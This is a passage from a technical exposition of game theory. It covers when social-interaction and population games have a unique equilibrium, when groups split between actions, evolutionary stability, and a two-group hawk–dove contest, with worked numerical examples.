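The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With J = 6, there are three solutions only if h lies between about −3.42 and −2.58. At h = 0, the only solution is m ≈ 0.998, where A is so attractive that almost nobody is close to indifferent. Uniqueness depends on the slope of the curve G(h + J·m) at the equilibria. If the slope is below 1 at all of them, there can be only one, since between any two such equilibria the curve would have to cross back over the line m, at a point where its slope is at least 1. If the slope is above 1 at any equilibrium, there is at least one more on each side.

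Spreading tastes out lowers their density. If we multiply everybody's taste by σ, the highest density is 1/(4σ) and the condition for uniqueness becomes J < 4σ. But when people are similar enough, several equilibria can exist, a result that Mason and Valentinyi (2003), in *Independence and Heterogeneity in Games of Incomplete Information*, credit to Edward Glaeser and José Scheinkman.

### Several groups and the spectral radius

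With several groups, a group can also influence itself through others. Volpe (2025), in *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions*, analyses the general case. Let m_k be the share of group k that plays A, and let J_kl measure how group l's share affects group k's gain from A. An equilibrium solves

m_k = G_k(h_k + J_k1·m_1 + J_k2·m_2 + …) for every group k.

Let D be the matrix of the effects J_kl, with row k multiplied by group k's density at the equilibrium. If the shares differ from the equilibrium by a small vector z, the best responses differ from it by Dz, the responses to those by D(Dz), and so on. These differences shrink to zero if the spectral radius of D, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1, and grow if it is above 1.

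Suppose that two groups have standard logistic tastes, and that each effect on its own members is 2 and on the other group 1:

J = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

If both shares rise by the same amount, both gains rise by 3 times that amount. If one share rises as much as the other falls, each gain changes by the same amount as its own share. The eigenvalues of J are therefore 3 and 1. No density exceeds 1/4, so the radius of D is at most 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, and the equilibrium is unique for every h.

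If we double the effects to [[4, 2], [2, 4]] and set h = −3 for both groups, there is an equilibrium in which half of each group plays A, because everybody's gain apart from taste is then −3 + 2 + 1 = 0. The density there is 1/4, so the radius is 6/4 = 1.5. When the two groups' shares are equal, they solve m = G(6m − 3), the equation we solved above, so shares of about 0.07 and 0.93 are also equilibria.

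There are no equilibria with unequal shares. If we apply the inverse of G to both sides of each group's equation and subtract one equation from the other, we find that log(m/(1 − m)) − 2m must be the same for both groups. This expression always increases with m, so the two shares must be equal.

Volpe proves in general that there is only one equilibrium if the radius is below 1 at every equilibrium. The proof uses the Poincaré–Hopf theorem, which extends the argument about crossings to several dimensions. It assigns each equilibrium +1 if the determinant of I − D is positive and −1 if it is negative, where I is the identity matrix. The theorem implies that these numbers add up to 1. The determinant is positive whenever the radius is below 1, so if this holds at every equilibrium, each one counts +1 and there can be only one.

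Applying the test at every equilibrium requires finding all of them first, but there are two ways to avoid this. One is to use the highest densities, as with [[2, 1], [1, 2]], which makes the test stricter than necessary. The other, available if no effect is negative, is to iterate best responses from m = (0, 0) and from m = (1, 1) and check whether both runs converge to the same point. For [[4, 2], [2, 4]], the first run converges to 0.07 and the second to 0.93, so the equilibrium is not unique.

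### Negative effects between groups

Volpe's uniqueness result holds whatever the signs of the effects, but when some effects are negative, a radius above 1 no longer implies several equilibria. Take one group with logistic tastes, J = −8 and h = 4. The right-hand side of m = G(4 − 8m) falls as m rises, so m = 0.5 is the only solution, although the slope there is −2. If everybody responds at once to a share of 0.51, the next shares are 0.48, 0.54 and 0.42, and the swings grow. If only a tenth of the group reconsiders at a time, the share settles at 0.5.

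Some games with negative effects between groups are conformity games with the actions renamed. Let J = [[4, −2], [−2, 4]] with h = −1 for both groups, so that people follow their own group and avoid the other. If we swap the names of A and B for group 2 only, we get exactly the game with J = [[4, 2], [2, 4]] and h = −3. Under the original names, the three equilibria are (0.07, 0.93), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.93, 0.07), so the equilibrium with the largest value for group 1 has the smallest value for group 2.

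Volpe's condition for such a relabelling to exist is that the product of the effects around any loop of groups is not negative. With two groups, neither group's effect on itself can be negative, and the two cross effects cannot have opposite signs. Matching pennies fails this condition because one group wants to match and the other wants to differ. Three groups that all avoid one another also fail it, because the product of three negative numbers is negative.

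The condition becomes harder to satisfy as groups are added. Volpe calculates that if any two groups either attract or repel each other, half of the possible patterns of attraction and repulsion satisfy the condition with three groups, but only one in 32,768 does with seven.

When the condition holds, a spectral radius above 1 at any equilibrium does imply that there are several equilibria. After the relabelling, D has no negative entries, so its spectral radius is an eigenvalue with an eigenvector that also has no negative entries. If the shares rise slightly from the equilibrium in proportion to that eigenvector, best responses raise them further, and repeating this step leads to a higher equilibrium. Lowering the shares in the same proportions leads to a third, lower equilibrium.

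Volpe also states this result under a broader condition, which requires only that some change of coordinates, not necessarily a relabelling, makes J non-negative. But the test uses D, which weights the rows of J by densities, and D can fail this condition even when J meets it. Let J = [[3, 1], [−1, 1]] and h = (−2, 0), so that group 1 follows group 2 while group 2 avoids group 1. In the coordinates m_1 + m_2 and m_1 − m_2, J becomes [[2, 0], [2, 2]], so the broader condition holds. Suppose both groups have logistic tastes, with a highest density of 0.3 in group 1 and 0.9 in group 2. Then there is an equilibrium in which half of each group chooses A, and the radius there is about 1.04.

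There is no other equilibrium, though. Group 1's equation allows more than half of group 1 on A only if more than half of group 2 is on A, and group 2's equation allows that only if less than half of group 1 is on A. A similar contradiction arises if less than half of group 1 is on A. A radius above 1 is therefore reliable evidence of several equilibria when the loop condition holds, or when J is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, which Volpe gives as another example of the broader condition. In other cases, whether there are several equilibria needs a separate check.

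The test also needs estimates of the effects, which are hard to get. Volpe applies the model to Project STAR, a large experiment on class sizes in American schools, and finds that boys and girls both conform more to their own gender. The method allows for unobserved differences between classrooms by comparing groups within the same classroom, so it recovers only differences such as J_11 − J_21. The matrices [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and [[4, 3], [3, 4]] have the same differences, but with standard logistic tastes, the first always gives a unique equilibrium, while the second can have a radius of 1.75.

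### A test that ignores signs

If the loop condition fails, a cruder argument may still give uniqueness. For each group, we add up the absolute values of all the effects on it and multiply the sum by the group's highest density. If the result is below 1 for every group, there is only one equilibrium.

Suppose there were two equilibria, and let k be the group whose share differs most between them, by Δ. Group k's gain then differs by at most Δ times the sum of the sizes of the effects on it. Its share differs by at most that amount times its highest density, which is less than Δ. This contradicts the assumption that its share differs by Δ. The same argument covers people who choose a number, such as hours of study. If everyone responds to a one-hour change in their peers' average by less than one hour, there is at most one equilibrium, whoever their peers are.

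The driving game in the previous section had three equilibria because drivers deterred the other group twice as much as their own. If we add logistic tastes with scale σ, their highest density is 1/(4σ). Each group has mass 1/2, so the effects on each group, per unit of a group's share, are −0.5 from its own drivers and −1 from the other group's, and their absolute values sum to 1.5. The test therefore guarantees a unique equilibrium if σ is above 0.375. In fact, the equilibrium is unique, with half of each group driving, for every σ of 0.125 or more. The test is cautious because it treats all effects as if they reinforced one another.

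Mason and Valentinyi use this kind of argument to prove uniqueness without assuming that people gain from doing what others do, in games where people know their own type but not other people's. In their simplest model, a person's payoff from action 1 is their type plus g(n), where n is the proportion of players choosing action 1 and g can be any bounded continuous function. Types are normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

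If types are independent, my own type tells me nothing about what others will do. The gain from action 1 then rises with my type whatever strategies they use, so everybody follows a cut-off rule. Only one cut-off is possible if

σ > k/√(2π) ≈ 0.4·k,

where k is a number at least twice as large as any value of g in size. For g(n) = J·n with a positive J, the only thing that matters in the proof is the gap g(1) − g(0) = J, and the condition reduces to the density test, since the highest density of the normal distribution is about 0.4/σ.

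For other functions g, the result depends on how people interact. The proof averages g over the types of the opponents a person might face, as if each person met one of them at random. In a population game the payoff usually depends on the total share n, and then the steepness of g matters as well as its range. Suppose that types have mean 0 and σ = 0.5, and that g rises steeply from −0.5 to 0.5 as n passes 0.5. With k = 1 the condition holds, because 0.5 exceeds 0.4, but if everyone responds to the total share, there are equilibria at n ≈ 0.16, 0.5 and 0.84.

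Mason and Valentinyi extend their theorem to finitely many players, several actions and types that are somewhat correlated. The correlation must be limited because a person's own type would otherwise reveal too much about what others will do. Uniqueness in global games, where people's signals are closely correlated, relies on a different argument, which a later section describes. *Heterogeneity and Uniqueness in Interaction Games* (Morris and Shin, 2003) covers both kinds of argument for games with conformity.

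### Does more difference between people remove multiplicity?

The density test suggests that models may have several equilibria only because they assume everybody is alike. Herrendorf, Valentinyi and Waldmann (1999) make this case for a model of industrialisation in *Ruling Out Multiplicity and Indeterminacy*. Workers choose between farming, where everybody produces one unit, and manufacturing, where output depends on the worker's own productivity and rises with the number of people in manufacturing. Each worker chooses once, at the start of working life, and newcomers steadily replace those who die.

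In a stationary state, the share of workers in manufacturing stays constant. Spreading productivity out around the worker who is indifferent in a chosen stationary state keeps that state stationary but changes how many workers are close to indifferent. If workers are similar enough, there are several stationary states, and the economy can follow infinitely many different paths near the chosen one. With an intermediate spread, there are still several stationary states, but the paths near the chosen one are separate from each other. With enough spread, there is only one stationary state, and a single path leads to it from any starting point.

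The uniqueness result assumes that some workers would choose manufacturing even if nobody else did, and that others would farm even if everybody else were in manufacturing. If instead nobody would enter an empty manufacturing sector and nobody would stay out of a full one, both extremes are stationary. Spreading out workers' productivities cannot remove these extremes, because it only moves workers around within a fixed range.

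Ciccone and Costain (2004) reply in *On payoff heterogeneity in games with strategic complementarities* that the result depends mainly on having two actions. They measure feedback by the slope of the average best response as a function of the average choice, which is J·g in the taste model. Two equilibria can exist only if feedback averages 1 on the interval between them.

If people choose an amount and nobody is at the limit of what they can choose, Ciccone and Costain show that spreading people out can raise or lower feedback, depending on the shape of individual responses. In a version of their example, let the payoff from manufacturing effort x be 2z√(s(m)·x) − x. Here z is a person's skill, m is average effort, and s(m) = 0.1 + 1.6m²/(1 + m²) captures the benefit of other people's effort. The best choice is x = z²·s(m), so equilibria solve

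m = (average of z²)·s(m).

If everybody has skill z = 1, the only equilibrium is m ≈ 0.12. If half have skill 0.5 and half have skill 1.5, average skill is still 1, but the average of z² rises to 1.25, and there are three equilibria, at m ≈ 0.21, 0.40 and 1.52. The more skilled half adds more effort than the less skilled half withdraws. This effect depends on how we measure differences between people. If we described them by z² instead of z, spreading out z² around an unchanged average would not change the equilibria.

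If people choose an amount between fixed limits, enough spread among them eliminates feedback, because almost everybody ends up at one limit or the other and ignores what others do. With only two actions, a given amount of feedback over a given range requires a minimum concentration of similar people, so the more evenly people are spread, the closer together any multiple equilibria must be. Ciccone and Costain stress that this is only a bound, and that a particular increase in spread can still raise feedback at the equilibrium.

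The messaging app shows how irregular the relationship can be even with two actions. In each row below, the average of h_1 and h_2 is −0.45:

| h | Equilibrium shares on the app |
|---|---|
| (−0.45, −0.45) | 0, 0.45, 1 |
| (−0.3, −0.6) | 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 1 |
| (0.05, −0.95) | 0.5, 0.95, 1 |
| (0.2, −1.1) | 0.5 |

A small difference between the groups adds equilibria, because one group can then join without the other. The equilibrium is unique only if the difference is large enough to give each group a dominant action.

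Ciccone and Costain conclude that the real question is whether enough people would do the same thing whatever others did. They doubt that enough would in cases such as an attack on a currency, where many people would have to keep their holdings while knowing that others were selling successfully, and they expect the mechanism to be too weak to matter in many applications. For two actions, the taste model can be used to estimate roughly how many such people uniqueness requires. Suppose that A and B are equally attractive, apart from taste, when half the population chooses each, so that h = −J/2. With logistic tastes, the equilibrium is unique only if J is at most 4σ. At that threshold, about 24% of people have tastes strong enough to choose the same action whatever everybody else does. At the corresponding threshold for normal tastes, the share is about 21%. In the example with J = 6 and σ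 = 1, which has three equilibria, the share is under 10%.

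## Checking whether each group plays a single action

A group can split between actions even when the equilibrium is unique. In the driving game with h = (0.4, 0.2), 80% of group 1 drives and the rest stay at home. We therefore have to test separately whether each group plays a single action, and in a small game we can do this by trying every assignment of one action to each group.

### Trying every assignment

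Assigning one action to each group determines a population state. That state is a group-pure equilibrium if no group has an action with a higher payoff there than its assigned one. The equilibrium is strict if each group's assigned action has a strictly higher payoff than all its alternatives.

The driving game with J = −1 and two groups of mass 1/2 has four assignments:

| Who drives | Share driving | Equilibrium if |
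|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | h_1 ≤ 0 and h_2 ≤ 0 |
| Group 1 only | 1/2 | h_2 ≤ 1/2 ≤ h_1 |
| Group 2 only | 1/2 | h_1 ≤ 1/2 ≤ h_2 |
| Everybody | 1 | h_1 ≥ 1 and h_2 ≥ 1 |

Suppose group 1 has the higher trip value and both trip values lie strictly between 0 and 1. The game has a group-pure equilibrium exactly when h_2 ≤ 1/2 ≤ h_1. Otherwise one group splits. For example, if h = (0.8, 0.6), all of group 1 and 20% of group 2 drive, so the share of drivers is 0.6.

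The 1/2 in this condition is the mass of group 1. If group 1 had mass m_1, the condition would be h_2 ≤ m_1 ≤ h_1. With h = (0.4, 0.2), group 1 splits if its mass is 0.5, but all of it drives if its mass is 0.3. Whether each group plays a single action therefore depends on the groups' sizes as well as their preferences.

With n actions and K groups there are n^K assignments, so 20 groups with two actions have more than a million. The structure of the game often reduces the number we need to check. In the driving game, a group drives only if every keener group does, so with 20 groups we need to check only 21 assignments.

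If every assignment fails, as all four do in matching pennies, an equilibrium still exists by Kakutani's theorem, but at least one group splits in every equilibrium. If an assignment passes strictly in a large crowding game or a monotone game, it is the only equilibrium, so the search can stop. Under conformity, the check finds only some of the equilibria. The messaging app with h = (−0.3, −0.6) has five equilibria. The check finds the three with shares 0, 0.5 and 1 but misses the tipping points at 0.3 and 0.6, where one group splits.

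### How many groups can split

In a large crowding game, the number of actions limits the number of split groups, however many groups there are. Milchtaich proves this with a graph that has a node for each group and each action, and an edge between each group and each of its best actions at the equilibrium. Generically, this graph has no cycles.

To see why, suppose that group 1 divides between actions A and B, group 2 between B and C, and group 3 between C and A. The lines for these groups form a cycle in the graph. If a small mass ε of group 1 moves from A to B, the same mass of group 2 from B to C, and the same mass of group 3 from C to A, each action's total mass stays the same, so payoffs do not change and everybody still plays a best action. The new state is another equilibrium, but large crowding games generically have only one. Milchtaich also shows that, generically, no group has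 a best action that none of its members use, so the argument covers every line in the graph.

A graph without cycles has as many lines as it has dots, minus the number of separate pieces. Here there are K + n dots, and the number of lines is the total number of best actions, added up over the groups. Therefore

(best actions of group 1 − 1) + … + (best actions of group K − 1) = n − (number of pieces) ≤ n − 1.

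A group with a single best action adds 0 to the left-hand side, and a split group adds at least 1, so at most n − 1 groups can split. The driving game with h = (0.5, 0.5) breaks the rule because both groups are indifferent between driving and staying at home. Its graph is a cycle that runs from group 1 to driving, to group 2, to staying at home, and back to group 1.

Milchtaich applies the result to animal species that choose among habitats. If 30 species share 5 habitats, at most 4 of them can use more than one, so at least 26 use only one. If one species uses all five, each of the others uses only one.

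The bound limits the number of groups that split, not the number of people in them. In a game with one group, the whole population may belong to a group that splits. With 100 groups of equal size and three actions, at most 2% of the population does.

Outside crowding games, more groups can split. In matching pennies, both groups split although there are only two actions, and small changes in payoffs do not remove the split. If payoffs depend only on the aggregate, they depend on n shares that add up to 1, so n − 1 numbers are free. Each tie fixes one of them, so barring coincidences there can be at most n − 1 ties, including under conformity. In matching pennies, each group's payoffs depend on the other group's behaviour, so two numbers are free and two ties can hold at once.

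### Single crossing

Ties matter in these games because the members of a group are identical, so they all become indifferent at once. If the members differ, only a few of them may be indifferent at a time. Bilancini and Boncinelli (2016), in *Strict Nash Equilibria in Non-Atomic Games with Strict Single Crossing*, give a condition that guarantees this, called strict single crossing. They rank the actions, and the people in each group by type. The condition is that if one type finds a higher action at least as good as a lower one, every higher type finds it strictly better, whatever other people do.

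They prove that in every individually pure equilibrium of such a game, everybody except a set of people of mass zero strictly prefers their own action. Higher types also never choose lower actions than lower types do.

Suppose there are n actions, and let a be a best action for one type and b a best action for a higher type. The lower type finds a at least as good as b, so if a were above b, the higher type would strictly prefer a, and b would not be a best action for that type. So a is never above b. Two types can therefore share at most one best action, which is the highest for the lower type and the lowest for the higher type. A type with two or more best actions covers at least one of the n − 1 gaps between neighbouring actions, and no two types cover the same gap. So at most n − 1 types in each group can be indifferent, and together they have mass zero if no single type has positive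 mass. With a continuum of actions, Bilancini and Boncinelli show that the indifferent types still form a countable union of sets of mass zero.

In the driving game, suppose that trip values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead of taking two values. In equilibrium, the half of the population with trip values above 0.5 drives, and only a person whose trip value is exactly 0.5 is indifferent. So when people differ in type, an equilibrium can be strict for almost everybody without being group-pure.

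Bilancini and Boncinelli's own example is a choice between a short and a long route, where congestion depends on the total length of the cars on each. If the owner of some car prefers the long route, the short one must be busier. Long cars cope worse with heavy traffic, so their owners should prefer the long route all the more. (The paper has "the shorter route" at this point, which must be a slip.)

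The condition requires that almost all members of a group can be ranked. Suppose they cannot, and everybody's payoff is the share of people who choose the same action. If the population divides equally among several actions, everybody is indifferent among them and nobody gains by switching. Groups of identical people also fail the condition, because their members cannot be ranked.

The paper also concludes that all equilibria of population games with single crossing are locally stable, but this does not follow. Let types t be spread evenly between −1/2 and 1/2, and let the gain from A over B be t + 2(m − 1/2), where m is the share on A. There is an equilibrium at m = 1/2, where everybody with a positive t plays A and only t = 0 is indifferent. But if m rises to 0.51, the 52% of the population with t above −0.02 prefer A. Once they all play A, 54% prefer it, and the share keeps rising until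 everybody plays A. Almost everybody has a strict preference at m = 1/2, but people with t close to 0 have only a slight one, and enough of them switch to make others switch too.

### Evolutionary stability

Biologists came to group purity by studying evolutionarily stable strategies. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it does better than any small number of mutants who behave differently. Within a single group, a split can be stable. In the hawk–dove game, two animals contest a resource worth 2. A hawk fights and a dove gives way. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win 2 or lose 5 through injury, so each earns −1.5 on average. A hawk takes the whole resource from a dove, and two doves share it. If a proportion x of the animals are hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3.5x on average and a dove earns 1 − x, so both earn the same at x = 0.4. If more animals become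 hawks, hawks earn less than doves and their numbers fall back.

Now suppose that every contest is between an owner and an intruder. It is still an equilibrium for 40% of each group to be hawks. But if a few more owners become hawks, owners still get the same payoff from either action, because their payoffs depend only on what the intruders do. Nothing brings the owners back to 40%. The intruders now face more hawks, so they do better as doves. As intruders become doves, owners do better as hawks, and the population moves further from the original split.

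Selten (1988, first published in 1980) showed in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* that evolutionarily stable strategies must be pure if opponents always have different roles. A strategy (x, y) means playing x as an owner and y as an intruder, and each animal is equally likely to have either role. The strategy is evolutionarily stable if every mutant strategy earns less than (x, y) does against animals that play (x, y) or, if the two earn the same there, less than (x, y) does against animals that play the mutant strategy.

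Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, proves that a rule is evolutionarily stable exactly when it is a strict equilibrium:

1. If (x, y) is a strict equilibrium, a mutant that behaves differently in either role earns less in that role, so the rule is stable.
2. If (x, y) is stable, it is an equilibrium. Otherwise a mutant that changed its behaviour in one role only could earn more.
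3. Suppose that (x, y) is stable but that another behaviour, z, does just as well as y for an intruder who meets x. Then the mutant rule (x, z) earns the same as (x, y) against ordinary animals. It also earns the same against other mutants. As an owner it plays x, just as an ordinary animal would, and as an intruder it meets an owner who plays x, whether that owner is a mutant or not. So (x, y) has no advantage over the mutant, which contradicts its stability.

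A strict equilibrium is group-pure, so an evolutionarily stable rule cannot contain a mixture. The third step would fail in the single-group hawk–dove game because mutants also meet one another in the same role, and extra hawks then fight each other.

The result extends to any number of groups. Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019), in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*, use a definition in which a state is stable if, whenever a small share of every group switches to the behaviour in some other state, these mutants do worse than the others in at least one group. Suppose some group has a second behaviour that does equally well, and the mutants differ from the others only in that group. The group faces the same behaviour as before, so its mutants earn as much as its other members. In the remaining groups, mutants behave like everybody else. The mutants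 therefore do worse in no group, and the state is not stable. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, note that another common definition, which adds up the mutants' payoffs over all the groups, also reduces to strict equilibrium.

Bauer and colleagues report the same equivalence for the replicator dynamic, in which the share of an action grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the group's average. When people meet only members of other groups, a state attracts all nearby states exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. Matching pennies has no strict equilibrium, and its shares circle around the split equilibrium forever. If mutation also makes people switch to heads or tails at random at a small constant rate, the shares instead spiral in to the split equilibrium, however small the rate.

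The equivalence also fails when members of a group meet one another, as in the contest in the next section. Biologists devised the two-species ESS and the Nash–Pareto pair to allow stable mixed states, and *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) proves that the two definitions are equivalent.

### Errors in the measured state

Sun and Guo call an equilibrium "state-robust" if each group's predicted behaviour remains a best response at every nearby state. An equilibrium in which a group splits between actions almost always fails this condition. If a split between actions i and j is a best response at every nearby state, then i and j must have equal payoffs at all of those states. Linear payoff functions that agree throughout a small region agree everywhere, so i and j would be duplicates of the same action.

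The remaining case is group-pure equilibria. If one of them is not strict, some unused action gives exactly the same payoff as the action in use, and a small change in payoffs would break the tie. Except when such ties occur, the state-robust equilibria of a game with linear payoffs are exactly its strict equilibria. In the two-group driving game with trip values between 0 and 1, the condition h_2 ≤ 1/2 ≤ h_1 tightens to h_2 < 1/2 < h_1.

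In the single-group hawk–dove game, the only equilibrium has 40% hawks. If the true proportion is 41%, doves do better, and if it is 39%, hawks do better, so the equilibrium fails the test and no state passes. The equilibrium is still evolutionarily stable because extra hawks make being a hawk less profitable, an effect the test does not account for.

Coordination games always have state-robust equilibria. Suppose a single group chooses among n actions, and each action's payoff is the share of people who choose it. Any equal division among some of the actions is an equilibrium, which gives seven equilibria for three actions. Only the three in which everybody chooses the same action are state-robust. If the actions are technical standards of different quality, the payoff might be q_i + λx_i, where q_i is the quality of standard i, x_i is its share of users, and λ measures how much users gain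 from compatibility. Universal use of standard i is then state-robust exactly when q_i + λ exceeds the highest quality. With qualities 3, 2 and 0 and λ = 1.5, only the first two standards meet this condition.

Sun and Guo also have an example with two groups, buyers and sellers, each of mass 1, who choose between platforms A and B. Everyone earns the mass of the other group on their platform, minus a fixed amount, say 0.5, for sellers on A. In one equilibrium, 75% of buyers and 50% of sellers use A. But if 76% of buyers are actually on A, a seller earns 0.26 there and 0.24 on B, so all sellers should use A. Only the two states in which everybody uses the same platform pass.

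For games with linear payoffs, the test takes at most one linear program for each action of each group. Each program searches for a small change in the state that would make the action better than the predicted behaviour. If such a change exists, the solution identifies the group, the action and the direction of error, such as underestimating how many buyers are on A.

Two kinds of equilibrium pass without being strict. In the first, some actions have identical payoffs. If a regulator accepts either of two equivalent forms, and the remaining option is worse, any division between the two forms passes. In the second, the errors that would change the best response cannot occur. Suppose one group of drivers has a trip value of 0, so its payoff from driving is −a. In equilibrium nobody drives, and everybody is indifferent because driving and staying at home both have a payoff of 0. The true share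 of drivers cannot be negative, so any error makes the payoff from driving less than 0, and staying at home remains a best response.

Rock–paper–scissors has no state-robust equilibrium either, because its only equilibrium has equal shares of the three actions. Sun and Guo treat the absence of such an equilibrium as a finding. Forecasters can still predict the equilibrium of such a game, but they need another reason to expect people to stay close to it. In the hawk–dove game, that reason is crowding, which returns the proportion of hawks to 40% after a disturbance. In standard rock–paper–scissors, where a tie has a payoff of 0, the shares circle around the equilibrium under the replicator dynamic without approaching it, so the dynamic gives no reason to expect people to stay close.

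## Working through a hawk–dove contest between two groups

A split between hawks and doves can be stable when animals meet only members of their own group, but not when they meet only members of another. Many contests fall between these extremes. A trader may bargain with neighbours on one day and with visitors from another village on the next. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, study such a mixture. Each person earns

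| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0 | 15 |
| **Dove** | 3 | 9 |

The rules are the same as in the earlier hawk–dove game, but the prize is now 12, the loser of a fight loses 18, and every player gets an extra 3.

There are two groups of equal size. Meetings with the other group have weight κ, and meetings with one's own group have weight 1 − κ. Each person uses the same action in every meeting, either because people cannot tell who belongs to which group or because the action is hard to change from one meeting to the next, like a firm's incentive scheme.

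### The equilibria for every κ

Let x be the share of hawks in group 1 and y the share in group 2. Among the people a member of group 1 meets, the share of hawks is

s_1 = (1 − κ)x + κy,

and for a member of group 2 it is s_2 = (1 − κ)y + κx. Someone who meets a share s of hawks earns 15(1 − s) as a hawk and 3s + 9(1 − s) as a dove, so the gain from being a hawk is 6 − 9s. Hawk is better if s is below 2/3, dove is better if s is above 2/3, and at 2/3 both pay 5.

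We can now go through the possible cases.

**If both groups split**, s_1 and s_2 both equal 2/3. Subtracting one equation from the other gives (1 − 2κ)(x − y) = 0, so x = y = 2/3 unless κ is 1/2. The state x = y = 2/3 is an equilibrium for every κ. If κ is 1/2, the only requirement is x + y = 4/3, so x can take any value from 1/3 to 1.

**Group 1 is all hawks and group 2 splits.** Setting s_2 = 2/3 with x = 1 gives

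y = (2 − 3κ)/(3 − 3κ),

which is positive only if κ is below 2/3. Members of group 1 must also meet no more hawks than members of group 2 do, because group 2 is indifferent and group 1 has to prefer hawk. Since s_1 − s_2 = (1 − 2κ)(1 − y), this requires κ to be at least 1/2.

**Group 1 is all doves and group 2 splits.** Then (1 − κ)y = 2/3, which requires κ ≤ 1/3. But group 1 must meet at least as many hawks as group 2, so κy ≥ (1 − κ)y, which requires κ ≥ 1/2. No κ satisfies both conditions, so this case never occurs.

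Suppose neither group splits between hawks and doves. If everybody were a hawk, everybody would want to be a dove, and vice versa. If group 1 is all hawks and group 2 all doves, then s_1 = 1 − κ and s_2 = κ, and nobody wants to switch if κ is at least 2/3.

The last three cases also have mirror images in which the groups trade places. Together they give:

| κ | Equilibrium shares of hawks (x, y) |
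|---|---|
| below 1/2 | (2/3, 2/3) |
| 1/2 | every pair that adds up to 4/3 |
| between 1/2 and 2/3 | (2/3, 2/3), and (1, y) and (y, 1) with y = (2 − 3κ)/(3 − 3κ) |
| 2/3 and above | (2/3, 2/3), (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

As κ rises from 1/2 to 2/3, the share of hawks in the group that splits falls from 1/3 to 0, passing 1/6 at κ = 0.6. The group-pure equilibria are strict only when κ > 2/3, because the doves are indifferent at κ = 2/3.

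When κ = 1/2, as in the driving game with h = (0.5, 0.5), a player is equally likely to meet a member of either group, so payoffs depend only on the aggregate. Hawks make up 2/3 of the whole population in every equilibrium, but the equilibrium state is not unique because the hawks can be divided between the groups in different ways.

Benndorf and colleagues show that, for a prize v and a cost c, group-pure equilibria appear once κ reaches the larger of v/c and 1 − v/c. If the cost is twice the prize, this threshold is 1/2, and the range of κ in which only one group splits vanishes. If the cost is more than twice the prize, the group that does not split in this range consists of doves instead of hawks.

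### Purity and multiplicity arrive together

The monotone condition, which guarantees a single equilibrium when it holds strictly, changes sign at κ = 1/2. If the shares of hawks change by z_1 and z_2, the sum in the condition is

−(9/2)·[(z_1 + z_2)² + (1 − 2κ)(z_1 − z_2)²].

This expression is negative for every change when κ < 1/2. At κ = 1/2, it is zero if one group gains as many hawks as the other loses, and above 1/2 the same change makes it positive. Rescaling one group's payoffs does not raise this threshold, because the weighted test, (1 − κ)² > κ², also fails once κ reaches 1/2.

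No value of κ gives an equilibrium that is both unique and group-pure. The groups are identical, so swapping their behaviour in any equilibrium also gives an equilibrium. A unique equilibrium must therefore have both groups behaving alike. If it were also group-pure, everybody would be a hawk or everybody a dove, and neither is an equilibrium. The same argument applies to any game between identical groups in which no equilibrium has everybody playing the same action.

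The loss of uniqueness also changes which states are stable. Suppose that, starting from (2/3, 2/3), the share of hawks rises by a small ε in group 1 and falls by ε in group 2. The share of hawks that members of group 1 meet then changes by (1 − 2κ)ε. If κ is below 1/2, they meet more hawks, so being a hawk becomes less attractive in group 1 and the disturbance dies out. If κ is above 1/2, they meet fewer hawks, since most of their meetings are with group 2, and even more of them want to be hawks. Benndorf and colleagues prove that under the replicator dynamic, (2/3, 2/3) attracts nearby states only for κ below 1/2. Between 1/2 and 2/3, the attractors are the two equilibria with one split group, and above 2/3 they are the two group-pure equilibria.

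Not everyone prefers the separated equilibrium, even though it has less fighting. At (2/3, 2/3), everyone earns 5 for any κ. In a separated equilibrium at κ = 0.6, the all-hawk group earns 7.5 and the split group still earns 5, so nobody is worse off. At κ = 0.8, the hawks earn 12 and the doves 4.2, and at κ = 1 they earn 15 and 3. When κ is above 2/3, the doves would be better off if both groups returned to (2/3, 2/3).

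### Groups that value the prize differently

Now let the prize be worth 12 to group 1 and 6 to group 2, with the cost still at 18 and κ = 0.4. For group 2, the payoffs become

| Group 2 | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 9 |
| **Dove** | 3 | 6 |

The gain from being a hawk rather than a dove is 6 − 9·s_1 in group 1 and 3 − 9·s_2 in group 2, where s_1 and s_2 are the shares of hawks that members of each group meet. If group 1 is all hawks and group 2 is all doves, members of group 1 meet 60% hawks and gain 6 − 5.4 = 0.6 from being hawks. Members of group 2 meet 40% hawks, so becoming hawks would change their payoff by 3 − 3.6 = −0.6. This state is therefore a strict, group-pure equilibrium.

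This equilibrium is also the only one. The lower prize changes a constant in group 2's gain but not the effects of other people's choices, so the sum above still applies. At κ = 0.4 that sum is negative for every change, so the game is strictly monotone.

If we repeat the case-by-case search for other values of κ, we find:

| κ | Hawks in group 1 | Hawks in group 2 | Other equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
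| 0 | 67% | 33% | none |
| 0.2 | 78% | 22% | none |
| from 1/3 to just below 2/3 | 100% | 0% | none |
| 2/3 | 100% | 0% | the reverse |
| above 2/3 | 100% | 0% | the reverse, and one in which both groups split |

Between 1/2 and 2/3, the game is no longer monotone, so only the search establishes that the equilibrium is unique. From 2/3 upwards, the group that cares less about the prize can win it, because its members meet so many doves from group 1.

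A difference between the groups has this effect only if it is large enough and the two groups' prizes lie on either side of 9. Group 1 can be all hawks and group 2 all doves only if the prize is worth at least 18(1 − κ) to group 1 and at most 18κ to group 2. At κ = 0.4, these limits are 10.8 and 7.2. With prizes of 12 and 8, group 1 is still all hawks, but about 7% of group 2 are hawks too. As κ approaches 1/2, both limits approach 9, so a tiny difference is enough if one prize is above 9 and the other below. With prizes of 12 and 11, group 2 would stay split however close κ came to 1/2 from below, because both prizes are above 9.

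### One group against two in the laboratory

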